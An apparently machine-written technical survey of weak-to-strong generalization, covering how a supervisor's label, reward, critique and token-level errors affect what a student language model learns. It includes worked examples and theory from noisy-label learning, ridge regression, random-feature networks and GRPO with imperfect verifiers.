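# Weak-to-strong and teacher-student supervision: how the quality of a supervisor's corrections limits what a student model learns

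## Supervisors, students and the signals between them

In teacher-student supervision, an AI model (the student) learns from answers, scores or comments given by another model or a person (the supervisor, or teacher). Supervisors make mistakes. If a supervisor labels statements as true or false with 70% accuracy, can a student trained only on those labels reach 80%?

A student model can outperform the supervisor that trains it. Training pushes the student towards agreement with its supervisor, and if the supervisor is right 70% of the time, a student that agreed on every statement would be too. But students often stop short of full agreement, and they may be correct where they disagree. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the OpenAI study that introduced the field's usual measure, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong language models on a weaker model's labels, and the students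 nearly always outscored their supervisors.

A supervisor counts as weak if it does the task worse than the student could after training on correct answers. Other supervisors are stronger than the student, such as when a company trains a small model on a large one's output. Sometimes the supervisor is the student itself, given extra information like a worked solution.

Models may soon produce work that no human reviewer can reliably check, which would make people weak supervisors. Burns and colleagues give the example of a million lines of complicated code. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) expect the same difficulty with plans and proofs. Researchers disagree about how far the results of experiments that use small models in place of human supervisors apply to people.

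### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, on a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then collect prompts with target answers and adjust the model's parameters so that the targets become more probable. For a prompt $x$ and a target $y$ of $T$ tokens, training lowers the loss

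$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

A target token to which the student already gave a probability of 90% adds about 0.1 to this sum, and one to which it gave 1% adds about 4.6, so the largest corrections come where student and target disagree. The formula does not account for whether the target is correct. Training on another model's answers is a form of distillation, in which a student is trained to match a teacher. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) shows that the loss from fine-tuning on answers sampled from the teacher is, up to a constant, an unbiased estimate of the loss for matching the teacher's full probabilities.

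In reinforcement learning the student writes its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write out the best solution to that trade-off. If $p_0(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ before training, $R(y)$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to

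$$p_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

If a student gives a good answer 1% of the time and a bad one 50% of the time, with rewards of 1 and 0, the good answer overtakes the bad one once $1/\beta$ exceeds $\log 50$, or about 3.9. Training can thus make a rare answer the usual one quite abruptly. An answer that the student never writes earns no reward, so training can't amplify it.

### Four kinds of signal

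A label is either an answer or the supervisor's probability for each possible answer (a soft label). The supervisor has to do the task to produce a label. If it is right 70% of the time, 30% of the fine-tuning targets are wrong, and the student is trained on them in the same way as on the right ones.

A reward is a number that scores an answer the student has written. To give one, the supervisor only has to recognise a good answer, which is often easier than producing one. For example, checking a completed sudoku takes less skill than solving it. A program or model that marks answers right or wrong is called a verifier. When answers can only be ranked as better or worse, people compare pairs of them, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices and supplies the reward.

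A reward based only on the final answer gives a student little information. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* gives the example of a student that answers an arithmetic problem with 21. A reward of zero moves the student away from that answer but doesn't show whether it got the order of operations wrong or made a calculation error, and the reward is no more detailed for a longer solution. A supervisor can score each step instead. According to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), step-level scores substantially outperform outcome-only scores, but they take more resources to produce, and in some subjects it is unclear what would make an intermediate step correct. The supervisor also has to follow the reasoning, which is harder than checking a final number against an answer key.

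A critique is a written comment on the student's answer. Jin and colleagues argue that critiques require the least of a weak supervisor, who need not solve the problem or find every error. The supervisor only has to point in a direction that does not mislead, for instance by noting that a condition is missing or suggesting that the student check a boundary case. In one of their tests, a small model solved 40% of 60 competition mathematics problems by itself, and a larger model solved 71.7%. When the larger model revised its answers after reading the small model's critiques, it reached 75%. This is a gain of only two problems, so it is weak evidence that the critiques helped.

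The gain was larger on a test of following instructions, from 61.6% to 72.1%, though part of it probably came from the second try rather than the critique. Jin and colleagues also selected critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one and reused them across sixteen attempts at each task. With these critiques, 88.0% of tasks still had at least one success, compared with 77.8% without critiques. On graduate-level science questions, the same kind of bad critique eliminated the benefit.

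The demand on the critic also appears lighter than it is. When Jin and colleagues later trained on critiques, they kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct, so they still needed a source of correct answers.

The richest signal is a probability for every token. The teacher reads a text and, at each position, gives the probability that it would have written the same token. In practice, only a model can do this. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, and each token's score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. If the student gave a token 60% and the teacher gives it 3%, the score is about −3. Thinking Machines compares learning from a reward to learning chess from wins and losses alone, and learning from token scores to having an engine grade every move.

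The teacher must assign sensible probabilities to every token the student writes, including those midway through a bad argument that the teacher would never have begun. In an example from Thinking Machines, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and overlooked that they melt. The teacher penalized the tokens that led the student's reasoning astray, but not the wrong final answer, because it followed predictably from the preceding text. Token scores measure agreement with the teacher, so they track correctness only as far as the teacher's probabilities do.

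A student can also learn more from fewer of the teacher's scores. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) compares training on the teacher's scores for every token with training on its scores for a random selection of tokens, using the same number of updates. A small student reached 38.4% on a mathematics test when trained on a random 80% of tokens, compared with 30.2% when trained on all of them.

### Ground truth, the ceiling and the performance gap recovered

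To find out whether a student has outgrown its supervisor, an experimenter needs the correct answers, or ground truth, and has to keep them from the student. Burns and colleagues set up three training runs. They fine-tuned a small model on ground truth, which made it the supervisor, and had it label questions that it had not seen. They fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those labels. Then they fine-tuned the same large model on ground truth instead, and its score is the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) places the student between the other two:

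$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student score} - \text{supervisor score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor score}}.$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, PGR is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that it reaches the ceiling despite the supervisor's errors. PGR is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor. This happened for 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), where the supervisor had learned from images unlike the ones it labeled.

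A student with a higher PGR is not necessarily more accurate. PGR is the fraction of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the student's ceiling that the student closes, so it also depends on the size of that gap. Burns and colleagues used an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy to supervise two students built on different pretrained networks. One reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 0.415. The other reached 60.7%, but its PGR was higher, at 0.578, because its ceiling was 63.7%.

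PGR is also unstable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. In the earlier example, with the supervisor at 60% and the ceiling at 80%, measuring the student one point too high moves PGR from 0.5 to 0.55. If the supervisor is at 78% and the student at 79%, with the same ceiling, PGR is again 0.5, but a one-point error in the student's score moves it to 0 or 1. If the ceiling is mismeasured as 78.2% instead, PGR is 5. Errors of this size are common, since a score near 80% on a thousand questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

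*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which applies the same ratio to a different floor and ceiling, reports noisy and sometimes extreme values for this reason. It therefore averages the scores before computing a single ratio. This makes the ratio more stable but hides the differences between datasets, so the raw scores are worth reading alongside it.

### Elicitation and teaching

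A weak supervisor cannot demonstrate abilities it lacks, so a student that ends up better than its supervisor must get the extra ability from somewhere else, most obviously its own pretraining. Burns and colleagues hope to draw on that pretraining. They reason that a model that can write complicated code should already be partly able to tell whether the code does what the user wanted, so the supervisor needs only to bring that ability out. This is called elicitation, as distinct from teaching the model a new ability.

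*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) gives toy models of elicitation and teaching. In the elicitation example, the question "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". A model that can already add may need only one example to learn which kind of answer the user wants. In the teaching example, a model has to learn the meanings of fifty invented words. An example of one word doesn't help with another, so the model has to see them all. If the examples arrive at random, this takes about 225 of them on average, because the last few missing words are slow to turn up. Both models might score zero before training. Donoway and colleagues therefore stress that testing what a model does unprompted cannot show whether it lacks an ability or has one that hasn't been elicited.

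The amount of training needed is a better clue to whether a model already had an ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that adjusting only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. So few parameters cannot store much new knowledge, and most of the ability must have been there already. *Bits That Count* likewise finds that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform comparably.

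Li and Liu argue that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each teach a model new behaviour or make behaviour it could already produce more common. To distinguish the two, they ask whether the model could practically have produced the behaviour before training, within some limit on attempts. If a model solved a problem once in a thousand tries before training and solves it every time afterwards, its test score rises sharply, but training has only made an available answer more common. The answer depends on how many attempts are allowed, so the distinction is partly a matter of degree.

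### Random and systematic error

Elicitation explains how a student could know better than its supervisor. Whether the student acts on that knowledge depends heavily on whether the supervisor's errors are random or systematic. An error is random if its probability depends on nothing about the input or the answer except whether the answer is correct. For example, a verifier makes random errors if every right answer has a 5% chance of being rejected and every wrong answer has a 20% chance of being accepted. A systematic error follows a pattern that a student could learn.

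The supervisor from the opening, which is right 70% of the time, labels 1,000 statements. If its errors are random, a student that judges every statement correctly will agree with about 700 of the labels. It could match more only by memorising individual errors, which would not help on new statements. If the student can already judge the statements correctly and does not memorise, the best pattern it can find in the labels is the truth, and it can score far above 80%.

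Now suppose the supervisor gets every short statement right and every long one wrong, and 300 of the 1,000 statements are long. Its accuracy is still 70%. But the rule "judge correctly, then reverse the answer if the statement is long" agrees with all 1,000 labels, while judging every statement correctly agrees with only 700. A student that fits the labels well will learn the reversal and score 70%, even if it could have scored higher with better labels.

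Burns and colleagues compared random and patterned label errors on language tasks. They started from correct labels and flipped the same number in each set, at random in one and on the longest inputs in another. The sets were equally accurate, but the students trained on them performed very differently. Whether errors form a learnable pattern also depends on the student, because errors that one model can predict from the input may be effectively random for another.

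## Theory: which of a teacher's errors a student copies

Theorists can calculate how much of a teacher's error ends up in its student when the models are simple enough to solve exactly. The oldest results, from the late 1980s, cover random label errors and, at the other extreme, errors that an adversary picks to do the most harm. A weak model's errors fall somewhere between the two. More recently, theorists have studied which of a weak model's errors the student can represent and how long it takes to learn them.

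### Random errors cost data, adversarial errors cost accuracy

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) studies a learner that must pick the right rule from a finite list. In the paper's running example, a customs official learns to recognise smugglers by sight from the results of past searches. Some results are wrong, for instance because a search missed a stash. Suppose each result is wrong with the same probability $\eta$, whoever the traveller is, and the official adopts the rule that disagrees with the fewest results.

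A rule that misjudges a fraction $d$ of travellers disagrees with a search result when the rule is wrong and the result right, or when the rule is right and the result wrong. Its expected rate of disagreement is

$$d(1-\eta) + (1-d)\eta = \eta + d(1-2\eta).$$

The true rule has $d = 0$, so it disagrees with a fraction $\eta$ of the results. As long as $\eta$ is below one half, every other rule disagrees more often, so with enough data the true rule disagrees with the fewest results. The errors only narrow the gap. For a rule that is wrong about 10% of travellers, the gap is 10 percentage points when all the results are correct, 6 points when 20% are wrong, and 2 points when 40% are wrong. Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many examples, so the number of examples needed grows as $1/(1-2\eta)^2$. Compared with error-free results, this is about 2.8 times as many examples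 at an error rate of 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

The best rule can be hard to find even with enough examples. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples is NP-complete (no known fast method solves every case), even when each rule is a list of conditions that must all hold.

The guarantee also fails once the error rate depends on the input. Angluin and Laird give an example with two possible inputs, both of which should be labeled "positive". The first makes up 10% of the examples, and the teacher gets it wrong 60% of the time. The second makes up the other 90%, and the teacher gets it wrong 48% of the time. Overall, 49.2% of the labels are wrong, which is fewer than half, and the correct rule disagrees with all of these. A rule that calls only the second input positive disagrees with 47.2% of the labels, so it fits them better than the correct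 rule does, and more data makes the learner more likely to choose it.

An adversary can do permanent damage with far fewer errors. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li considered an adversary who knows the truth and can replace a fraction $\eta$ of the examples, both inputs and labels, with anything. They proved that for almost any set of rules, no learner can guarantee an error rate below $\eta/(1-\eta)$, no matter how many examples or how much computing power it has. This limit is about 11% if the adversary controls 10% of the examples, and 25% if it controls 20%.

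The proof constructs two worlds that look the same to the learner. In the customs example, an adversary controls 20% of the records. In the first world, a quarter of smugglers are sailors and the rest are merchants. In the second, a quarter are musicians and the rest are merchants. When the official asks for records of smugglers in the first world, 20% are genuine records of sailors, 60% are genuine records of merchants, and 20% are fake records of musicians supplied by the adversary. In the second world, the official sees the same mix, but the musician records are genuine and the sailor records are fake. The official therefore can't tell which world is the real one, and a wrong guess misses a quarter of all smugglers. The adversary can disguise the records of honest travellers the same way.

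According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), many efficient algorithms can reach any desired accuracy if random errors affect fewer than half of the labels, but with adversarial errors, the learner's own error rate essentially cannot fall below the noise rate.

A weak teacher is less dangerous than this adversary because it doesn't choose the questions and its errors aren't designed to mislead. But its errors aren't random either, because it tends to get the same kinds of question wrong every time.

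### The part of the error that the student can represent

It is easiest to see which errors a student copies when answers are numbers, such as the solubility of a molecule, and a model's error is measured as the average squared difference between its answers and the correct ones. The correct answers are $f$ and the teacher's are $g = f + e$, where $e$ is the teacher's error on each input.

The last layer of a neural network computes a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that the earlier layers extract from the input. Suppose that training the student changes only those weights, which limits the functions it can represent. If we treat each function as a point in space, and the average squared difference between two functions as their squared distance, the functions the student can represent form a flat surface. Training on the teacher's labels moves the student to the point on that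 surface nearest to the teacher's function $g$, which is the foot of the perpendicular from $g$.

Now split the teacher's error into a part $e_\parallel$ that lies along the surface and a part $e_\perp$ at right angles to it. If the correct answers $f$ lie on the surface, the nearest point to $g$ is $f + e_\parallel$. The student keeps the errors it can represent and drops the others. By Pythagoras's theorem,

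$$\|e\|^2 = \|e_\parallel\|^2 + \|e_\perp\|^2.$$

The left-hand side is the teacher's error, and the first term on the right is the student's. The last term is the misfit, the remaining disagreement between the trained student and its teacher's labels. The student's gain over its teacher therefore equals the misfit.

Suppose a teacher that grades essays makes two uncorrelated kinds of error. It favours long essays, and it also has an erratic preference that depends on details of its own features. If the length error has size 1 and the erratic error has size 2, the teacher's squared error is $1 + 4 = 5$. A student whose features capture length but not the erratic pattern copies only the length error, so its squared error is 1. A student whose features capture only the erratic pattern has a squared error of 4, and one whose features capture both has 5, the same as the teacher. All three students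 learned from the same labels, so the teacher's squared error alone could not be used to predict which student would do best.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a more general version. It guarantees a gain of at least the misfit for any convex set of functions, meaning one that contains every blend of two of its members. The teacher, the trained student and the truth form a triangle. If the angle at the student were acute, a small step from the student towards the truth would land closer to the teacher, so the student would not be the nearest point in the set to the teacher. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, and the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

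This relation is attractive because measuring the misfit requires no correct answers. Charikar and colleagues tested it on 100 synthetic tasks, with a two-layer network teaching an eight-layer one, and the gain matched the misfit almost exactly. Then, on a real dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, they trained the same student on each of eight weak teachers and ranked the results by the teacher's error minus the misfit. The top-ranked student had the lowest true error, but all eight students did worse than the subtraction predicted, by 0.04 to 0.17 on errors of about 1.1 to 1.2. The theorem assumes that the student's features can represent the truth exactly and that labels are unlimited, and neither assumption holds for real students.

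A large misfit between student and teacher can mean that the student dropped the teacher's errors or that it dropped correct answers. The second is the concern when the truth is far from anything the student can represent. Charikar and colleagues swapped the two networks, so that the eight-layer one taught the two-layer one, and the misfit then equalled how much worse the student did than its teacher. The same thing happened when they kept the original roles but used less pretraining data, because the smaller network had then learned the better features.

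### What stops the student from copying everything

Large networks can represent almost any function, including one that reproduces their teacher's mistakes. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, studied two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so training changes only the output weights. The teacher has a limited number of neurons and the student has infinitely many. If the student is trained for long enough by plain fine-tuning on unlimited labels from the teacher, it reproduces the teacher's mistakes, and its error converges to exactly the teacher's error.

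Burns and colleagues nevertheless found that students nearly always outscored their supervisors. The two findings are compatible because the student usually doesn't become a perfect copy of its teacher. Training may end early, a penalty may keep the weights small, or there may be too few labels. Each of these filters the teacher's answers, which helps if it removes more errors than correct answers.

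**Early stopping.** Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, introduced the setup that Oliveira and Paquette use, and showed that a student can outperform its teacher without being anything like GPT-4. The student learns different patterns at different speeds. After training for a time $t$, it has absorbed a fraction

$$1 - e^{-\psi t}$$

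of a pattern in the teacher's answers, where $\psi$ is the speed for that pattern. Take a fast pattern with $\psi = 1$ and a slow one with $\psi = 0.01$. At $t = 5$ the student has learned 99% of the fast pattern and 5% of the slow one. At $t = 500$ it has learned at least 99% of both.

Stopping at $t = 5$ helps if the truth is mostly in the fast patterns and the teacher's errors are mostly in the slow ones. This is reasonable to expect in these networks, because the student learns simple functions first and a teacher with few neurons makes most of its errors in patterns near the limit of the complexity it can handle. If part of the truth is in slow patterns, stopping early also prevents the student from learning that part.

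Ridge regularisation penalises large weights, which shrinks everything the student learns. Suppose the true weights have an average squared size of 1, and the teacher's estimate of each one includes independent noise with a variance of 0.5, so the teacher's error is 0.5 per weight. With plentiful labels and a ridge penalty of 0.5, the student learns each of the teacher's weights multiplied by two thirds. It loses a third of the true weight, which adds 1/9 to its error, and keeps two thirds of the noise, which adds 2/9. Its total error is 1/3 per weight, lower than the teacher's.

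Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that in plain ridge regression a student can beat its teacher only if the teacher's penalty was too low to shrink its weights enough. In that case, a student with more labels than weights can always beat the teacher by adding a small enough penalty. A student with fewer labels than weights needs a penalty within a certain range, and sometimes no penalty works. Moniri and Hassani also found that a student can beat even a perfectly tuned teacher by penalising some weights more than others. This works better than any uniform penalty if the weights penalised least are the ones that matter for the task.

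Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, asked whether the student can also improve faster than its teacher as data grow. For example, the teacher's error might fall as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, while the student's falls as 1/n. They found that this is impossible if the teacher is optimally tuned. If the teacher is badly tuned and noise dominates its error, the right penalty and model size always give the student a faster rate. In some cases the student reaches the best rate any method could achieve, even though the teacher's error never approaches zero. These large gains come from repairing the teacher's poor training, so they are little evidence of what a student can gain from a teacher that is weak because it is small.

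**A limited number of labels.** Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether any gain remained after removing the other advantages. Their teacher and student share the same features and training rule, with no penalty and no early stopping. Suppose the teacher's answer is a weighted sum of 1,000 features. Each label gives the student one equation in 1,000 unknowns, so with 1,000 labels it can solve for every weight and copy the teacher exactly. With only 300 labels, many sets of weights fit, and training produces the one with the smallest overall size.

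The part of the teacher's labels that a student fails to learn may be mostly noise or mostly truth, depending on the number of labels and how the inputs vary. Zeinalpour and Najafi calculated when the student outperforms the teacher, and found that with too few labels it doesn't learn enough of the truth, while with too many it learns the teacher's noise too. In some cases, the student outperforms the teacher in two separate ranges of label counts. Zeinalpour and Najafi note that students in distillation experiments on language models also lose their advantage over a weak teacher as they train on more of its labels.

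More weak labels harm the student only in some cases, though. Zeinalpour and Najafi also studied a student with more features than its teacher. If labels are scarcer than the student's features, the limited number of labels filters the teacher's errors, and adding many more labels spoils this filtering. If features are scarcer, the filtering comes from their limited number instead, and extra labels only make the student's estimates more precise.

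### How large the gain can be

Medvedev and colleagues proved a limit on how much a student can improve on its teacher in random-feature networks, and Oliveira and Paquette derived the same limit in a form that allows exact calculation. If errors are scaled so that a model that always answers zero has an error of 1, the student's error is at least the square of the teacher's. Better teachers therefore allow proportionally larger gains. A teacher with an error of 0.5 can produce a student with an error of 0.25 at best, and a teacher with an error of 0.1 can produce a student with an error of 0.01.

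The reason is easiest to see when the truth is a single pattern. A teacher with few neurons finds the closest approximation that its neurons allow. If its error is 0.1, its answers contain 0.9 of the true pattern plus some stray patterns unrelated to the truth. The missing tenth of the true pattern contributes $0.1^2 = 0.01$ to the error, and the stray patterns contribute the remaining 0.09. A perfect filter removes the stray patterns and leaves the student with 0.9 of the true pattern, so its error is 0.01. To do better, the student's answers would have to contain more of the true pattern than the teacher's do, but a student that starts from zero and moves towards the teacher's answers never overshoots them.

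When the truth contains several patterns, the teacher may miss a different fraction of each. The limit still holds because the average of squares is never less than the square of the average.

Oliveira and Paquette showed that a student can reach this limit, up to a constant factor, if the truth is a single pattern and training stops at the right moment. Their proof assumes that the random features behave statistically like Gaussian ones, which their simulations support. When the truth mixes a simple pattern with a faint complicated one, the two patterns can require different stopping times. By the time the student has learned the faint pattern, it has also learned some of the teacher's errors about the simple one. In their example, the best student's error was proportional to the teacher's error to the power 5/3, instead of its square. Ignoring constants, a teacher error of 0.001 would give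 a student error of 0.00001, ten times the quadratic limit.

The problem is more serious when the target includes something the teacher lacks the capacity to learn. Oliveira and Paquette gave an example in which the teacher misses a faint pattern almost entirely. No matter when its training stops, the student improves on the teacher by at most a constant factor, even as the problem grows and the teacher's error shrinks towards zero. The student can reduce errors in what the teacher learned, but the labels contain almost nothing about the missing pattern.

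This limit holds only for a student that begins with no knowledge of the task, so it does not rule out elicitation. Moniri and Hassani analysed a pretrained student on a task with an easy component specific to that task and a hard component common to many tasks. Their teacher learns only the easy component. The student learns the easy component from the teacher's labels and keeps the hard one from pretraining.

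### Choosing among several teachers

A developer with several weak models or human experts has to decide whose labels to use. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, showed that it can be badly wrong to choose the most accurate one, or a weighted average that minimises the combined error. This happens for the same reason that a single teacher's score doesn't determine its student's.

The student described earlier can represent the length error but not the erratic one. Teacher A has an error of $(2, 0)$ and teacher B an error of $(1, 3)$, so their squared errors are 4 and 10. The student copies only the first number, the length error. Its squared error is therefore 4 when trained on A's labels and 1 when trained on B's, so it learns better from B even though B is less accurate overall.

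Averaging doesn't solve the problem. The mixture with the lowest error of its own puts 80% of the weight on A and 20% on B, for an error of $(1.8, 0.6)$ and a squared error of 3.6. A student trained on that mixture has a squared error of $1.8^2 = 3.24$, more than three times its error when trained on B alone. Li and Cai proved that this ratio has no upper limit. However, it compares errors above the student's ceiling, so it can be very large even when the absolute difference is moderate.

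Li and Cai used synthetic ensembles of teachers to test how well a teacher's accuracy predicts its value to the student. The rank correlation between the two was 0.70 when errors pointed in all directions equally and 0.34 when they had more structure. Accuracy was thus a useful but unreliable guide in these simulations, and they leave open how well this holds for real models.

#### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the choice

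It would be convenient to pick the best teacher by running all of them, and all of their students, on large numbers of unlabelled inputs. Li and Cai proved that this can't work in general, with a small example that is easy to check. Each input consists of three independent coin flips, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each worth $+1$ or $-1$. The two teachers answer

$$g_1 = 2u + z + v, \qquad g_2 = -2u + z - v.$$

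The student can represent $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. It learns $2u + z$ from the first teacher and $-2u + z$ from the second. The truth is either $\tfrac{1}{2}u + v$ or $-\tfrac{1}{2}u - v$.

Each error is the sum of the squared coefficients that remain after subtracting the truth. If the truth is $\tfrac{1}{2}u + v$, the first teacher differs from it by $1.5u + z$, so its error is $2.25 + 1 = 3.25$. Its student differs from the truth by $1.5u + z - v$, so the student's error is $2.25 + 1 + 1 = 4.25$. The same calculation gives the other entries.

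| | Truth is $\tfrac{1}{2}u + v$ | Truth is $-\tfrac{1}{2}u - v$ |
|---|---|---|
| First teacher's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Error of its student | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Second teacher's error | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Error of its student | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best weights (first, second) | 5/8, 3/8 | 3/8, 5/8 |

The teachers and students give the same answers in both worlds, and only the correct answers differ. Any way of choosing a teacher without the correct answers must therefore make the same choice in both worlds, even though the better teacher in one is the worse teacher in the other. The example shows that, without the correct answers, nobody can tell which teacher is more accurate. It doesn't show that accuracy is misleading, since the more accurate teacher does have the better student here.

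Misfit doesn't predict whether the student improves on its teacher either. The student always drops a term of $v$ or $-v$, so the misfit is 1 in all four cases. Yet the error of a student trained on the first teacher is 1 higher than the teacher's in the first world, where the dropped $v$ was correct, and 3 lower in the second, where it had the wrong sign. The identity between gain and misfit fails because the truth includes a $v$ term, which the student cannot represent.

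In this example, not knowing which world holds raises the student's error only slightly. Giving both teachers equal weight produces an error of 2.25 in either world, which is 0.25 more than the 2 achieved with the best weights. Li and Cai show that no procedure without correct labels can guarantee a smaller expected excess. A student trained on ground truth would have an error of 1.

For a related reason, agreement between teachers can't replace correct labels. If every teacher gives the same wrong answer, their answers look the same as they would if that answer were correct. Comparing the teachers shows how their errors differ but not the error they share, and the shared error can change the best weights to give the teachers. Methods that infer reliability from agreement therefore need an assumption about how the teachers' errors are related, and Li and Cai note that unlabelled data can't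 verify it. Researchers have since measured how similar models' errors are in practice.

#### What a few correct labels buy

In the two-world example, one reliable label is enough to identify the truth, because the two possible truths give opposite answers to every input.

In general, too, choosing weights takes few correct labels compared with learning the task. A student may have thousands of features, but choosing among $m$ teachers requires at most $m - 1$ numbers, which describe how the truth lines up with the differences between their students. If the labels have an average squared size of at most 1 for every input, then with $n$ correct labels the expected excess error from imperfect weights is at most about $(m-1)/n$. With five teachers and 400 correct labels, that is at most about 0.01. Li and Cai proved that no method can do much better in the worst case, and in their simulations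 the excess roughly doubled each time the number of unresolved directions doubled.

Correct labels may still be more valuable as training data for the student. Li and Cai found that combining weak teachers with correct labels beats using correct labels alone when those labels are few relative to the complexity of the task and some mixture of the teachers is already good. The advantage disappears as correct labels accumulate, because choosing better weights can't remove an error that remains in every mixture. Random sampling is another limit, because if the teachers differ mainly on a rare kind of question, hundreds of randomly chosen correct labels may include no questions of that kind.

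### What linear models leave out

Almost all of these results concern squared error, while many of the experiments on language models measure accuracy on questions with discrete answers. A student can have a lower squared error than its teacher without being more accurate. Suppose a statement is true and the teacher gives it a probability of 0.30. A student that gives it 0.45 has a much lower squared error, but both label the statement false. Charikar and colleagues did not cover classification. Mulgund and Pabbaraju later extended the misfit result to a broader family of losses (Bregman divergences), as Zeinalpour and Najafi note, but a lower loss still doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers.

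Most of the proofs also assume that the same linear rule turns any set of labels into a student. Li and Cai point out that retuning the training settings for each mixture of teachers, which developers routinely do, breaks this assumption. A linear student trained on a mixture of teachers' labels is the same mixture of the students trained on each teacher's labels separately, so the theory excludes any case in which labels from one teacher change what the student learns from another.

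The largest gap is that fine-tuning a language model usually changes its features as well as the weights on them. A student with fixed features can never learn to copy an error it couldn't represent at the start. A network that changes its features can learn to represent such errors, which ought to make copying easier. But Moniri and Hassani note that Burns and colleagues got substantially larger gains when they updated the features than when they trained only a final layer. Updating the features may also give the student better access to what it learned in pretraining, and the linear results can't show which effect is larger. Moniri and Hassani's own analysis of changing features covers only a single step of gradient descent in a two-layer network.

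## Theory: learning from rewards that are sometimes wrong

A wrong label gives the student a wrong answer to imitate, while a wrong reward changes how often the student writes one of its own answers. Because the student writes many answers to each question, the rewards on the other answers can offset a wrong reward on one of them. Whether they do depends on how the verifier's mistakes are distributed.

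### Comparing answers within a group

Developers often train reasoning models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the student's other answers to the same question. The student writes a group of answers, say eight, and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes answers with a positive result more probable and those with a negative result less probable.

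If the verifier accepts two of the eight answers, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted answer scores about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If it accepts six, each accepted answer scores only about +0.58, so an accepted answer counts for more when fewer are accepted. If the verifier accepts all eight or rejects all eight, every score is zero and the student learns nothing from the question.

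### Why the push is proportional to J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether a verifier's errors only slow this process down or also change where it ends. Suppose the verifier's errors are random, and it accepts a right answer with probability $a$ and a wrong one with probability $b$. Youden's index is then $J = a - b$, which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that flips a coin.

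If a fraction $c$ of the student's answers are right, the average reward is

$$q = ca + (1-c)b = b + cJ.$$

A right answer earns $a$ on average, which is $(1-c)J$ above the group average. A wrong answer earns $b$, which is $cJ$ below it. After division by the standard deviation, $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$, the average difference between right and wrong answers is

$$\frac{(1-c)J}{\sigma} + \frac{cJ}{\sigma} = \frac{J}{\sigma}.$$

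For example, a verifier that rejects 5% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.75. If the student is right 40% of the time, the average reward and $\sigma$ are both 0.5. Right answers then score +0.9 on average and wrong ones −0.6, a difference of 1.5, compared with 2.04 for a perfect verifier.

If both error rates equal $\eta$, then $J = 1 - 2\eta$. In Angluin and Laird's analysis, random label errors multiply the gap between the true rule and other rules by this same factor.

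### Above, at and below zero

Rad and colleagues next worked out how fast the student's accuracy changes. With one kind of right answer, one kind of wrong answer and a learning rate $k$, the expected change is

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = k\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,[c(1-c)]^2.$$

Every factor except $J$ is positive as long as the student is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction of learning. Accuracy rises towards 100% if $J$ is above zero and falls towards zero if $J$ is below zero. If $J$ is zero, accuracy drifts with no expected direction. A verifier that accepts 50% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones is only slightly misleading, but with enough training it would leave the student with no right answers. Rad and colleagues saw all three outcomes when they injected random errors into training runs.

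When $J$ is positive, random errors slow the student down but don't change where it ends up, so more training can make up for a poor verifier. The paper summarises this as "rate, not fate" and roughly estimates that training takes twice as long when $J$ is 0.5.

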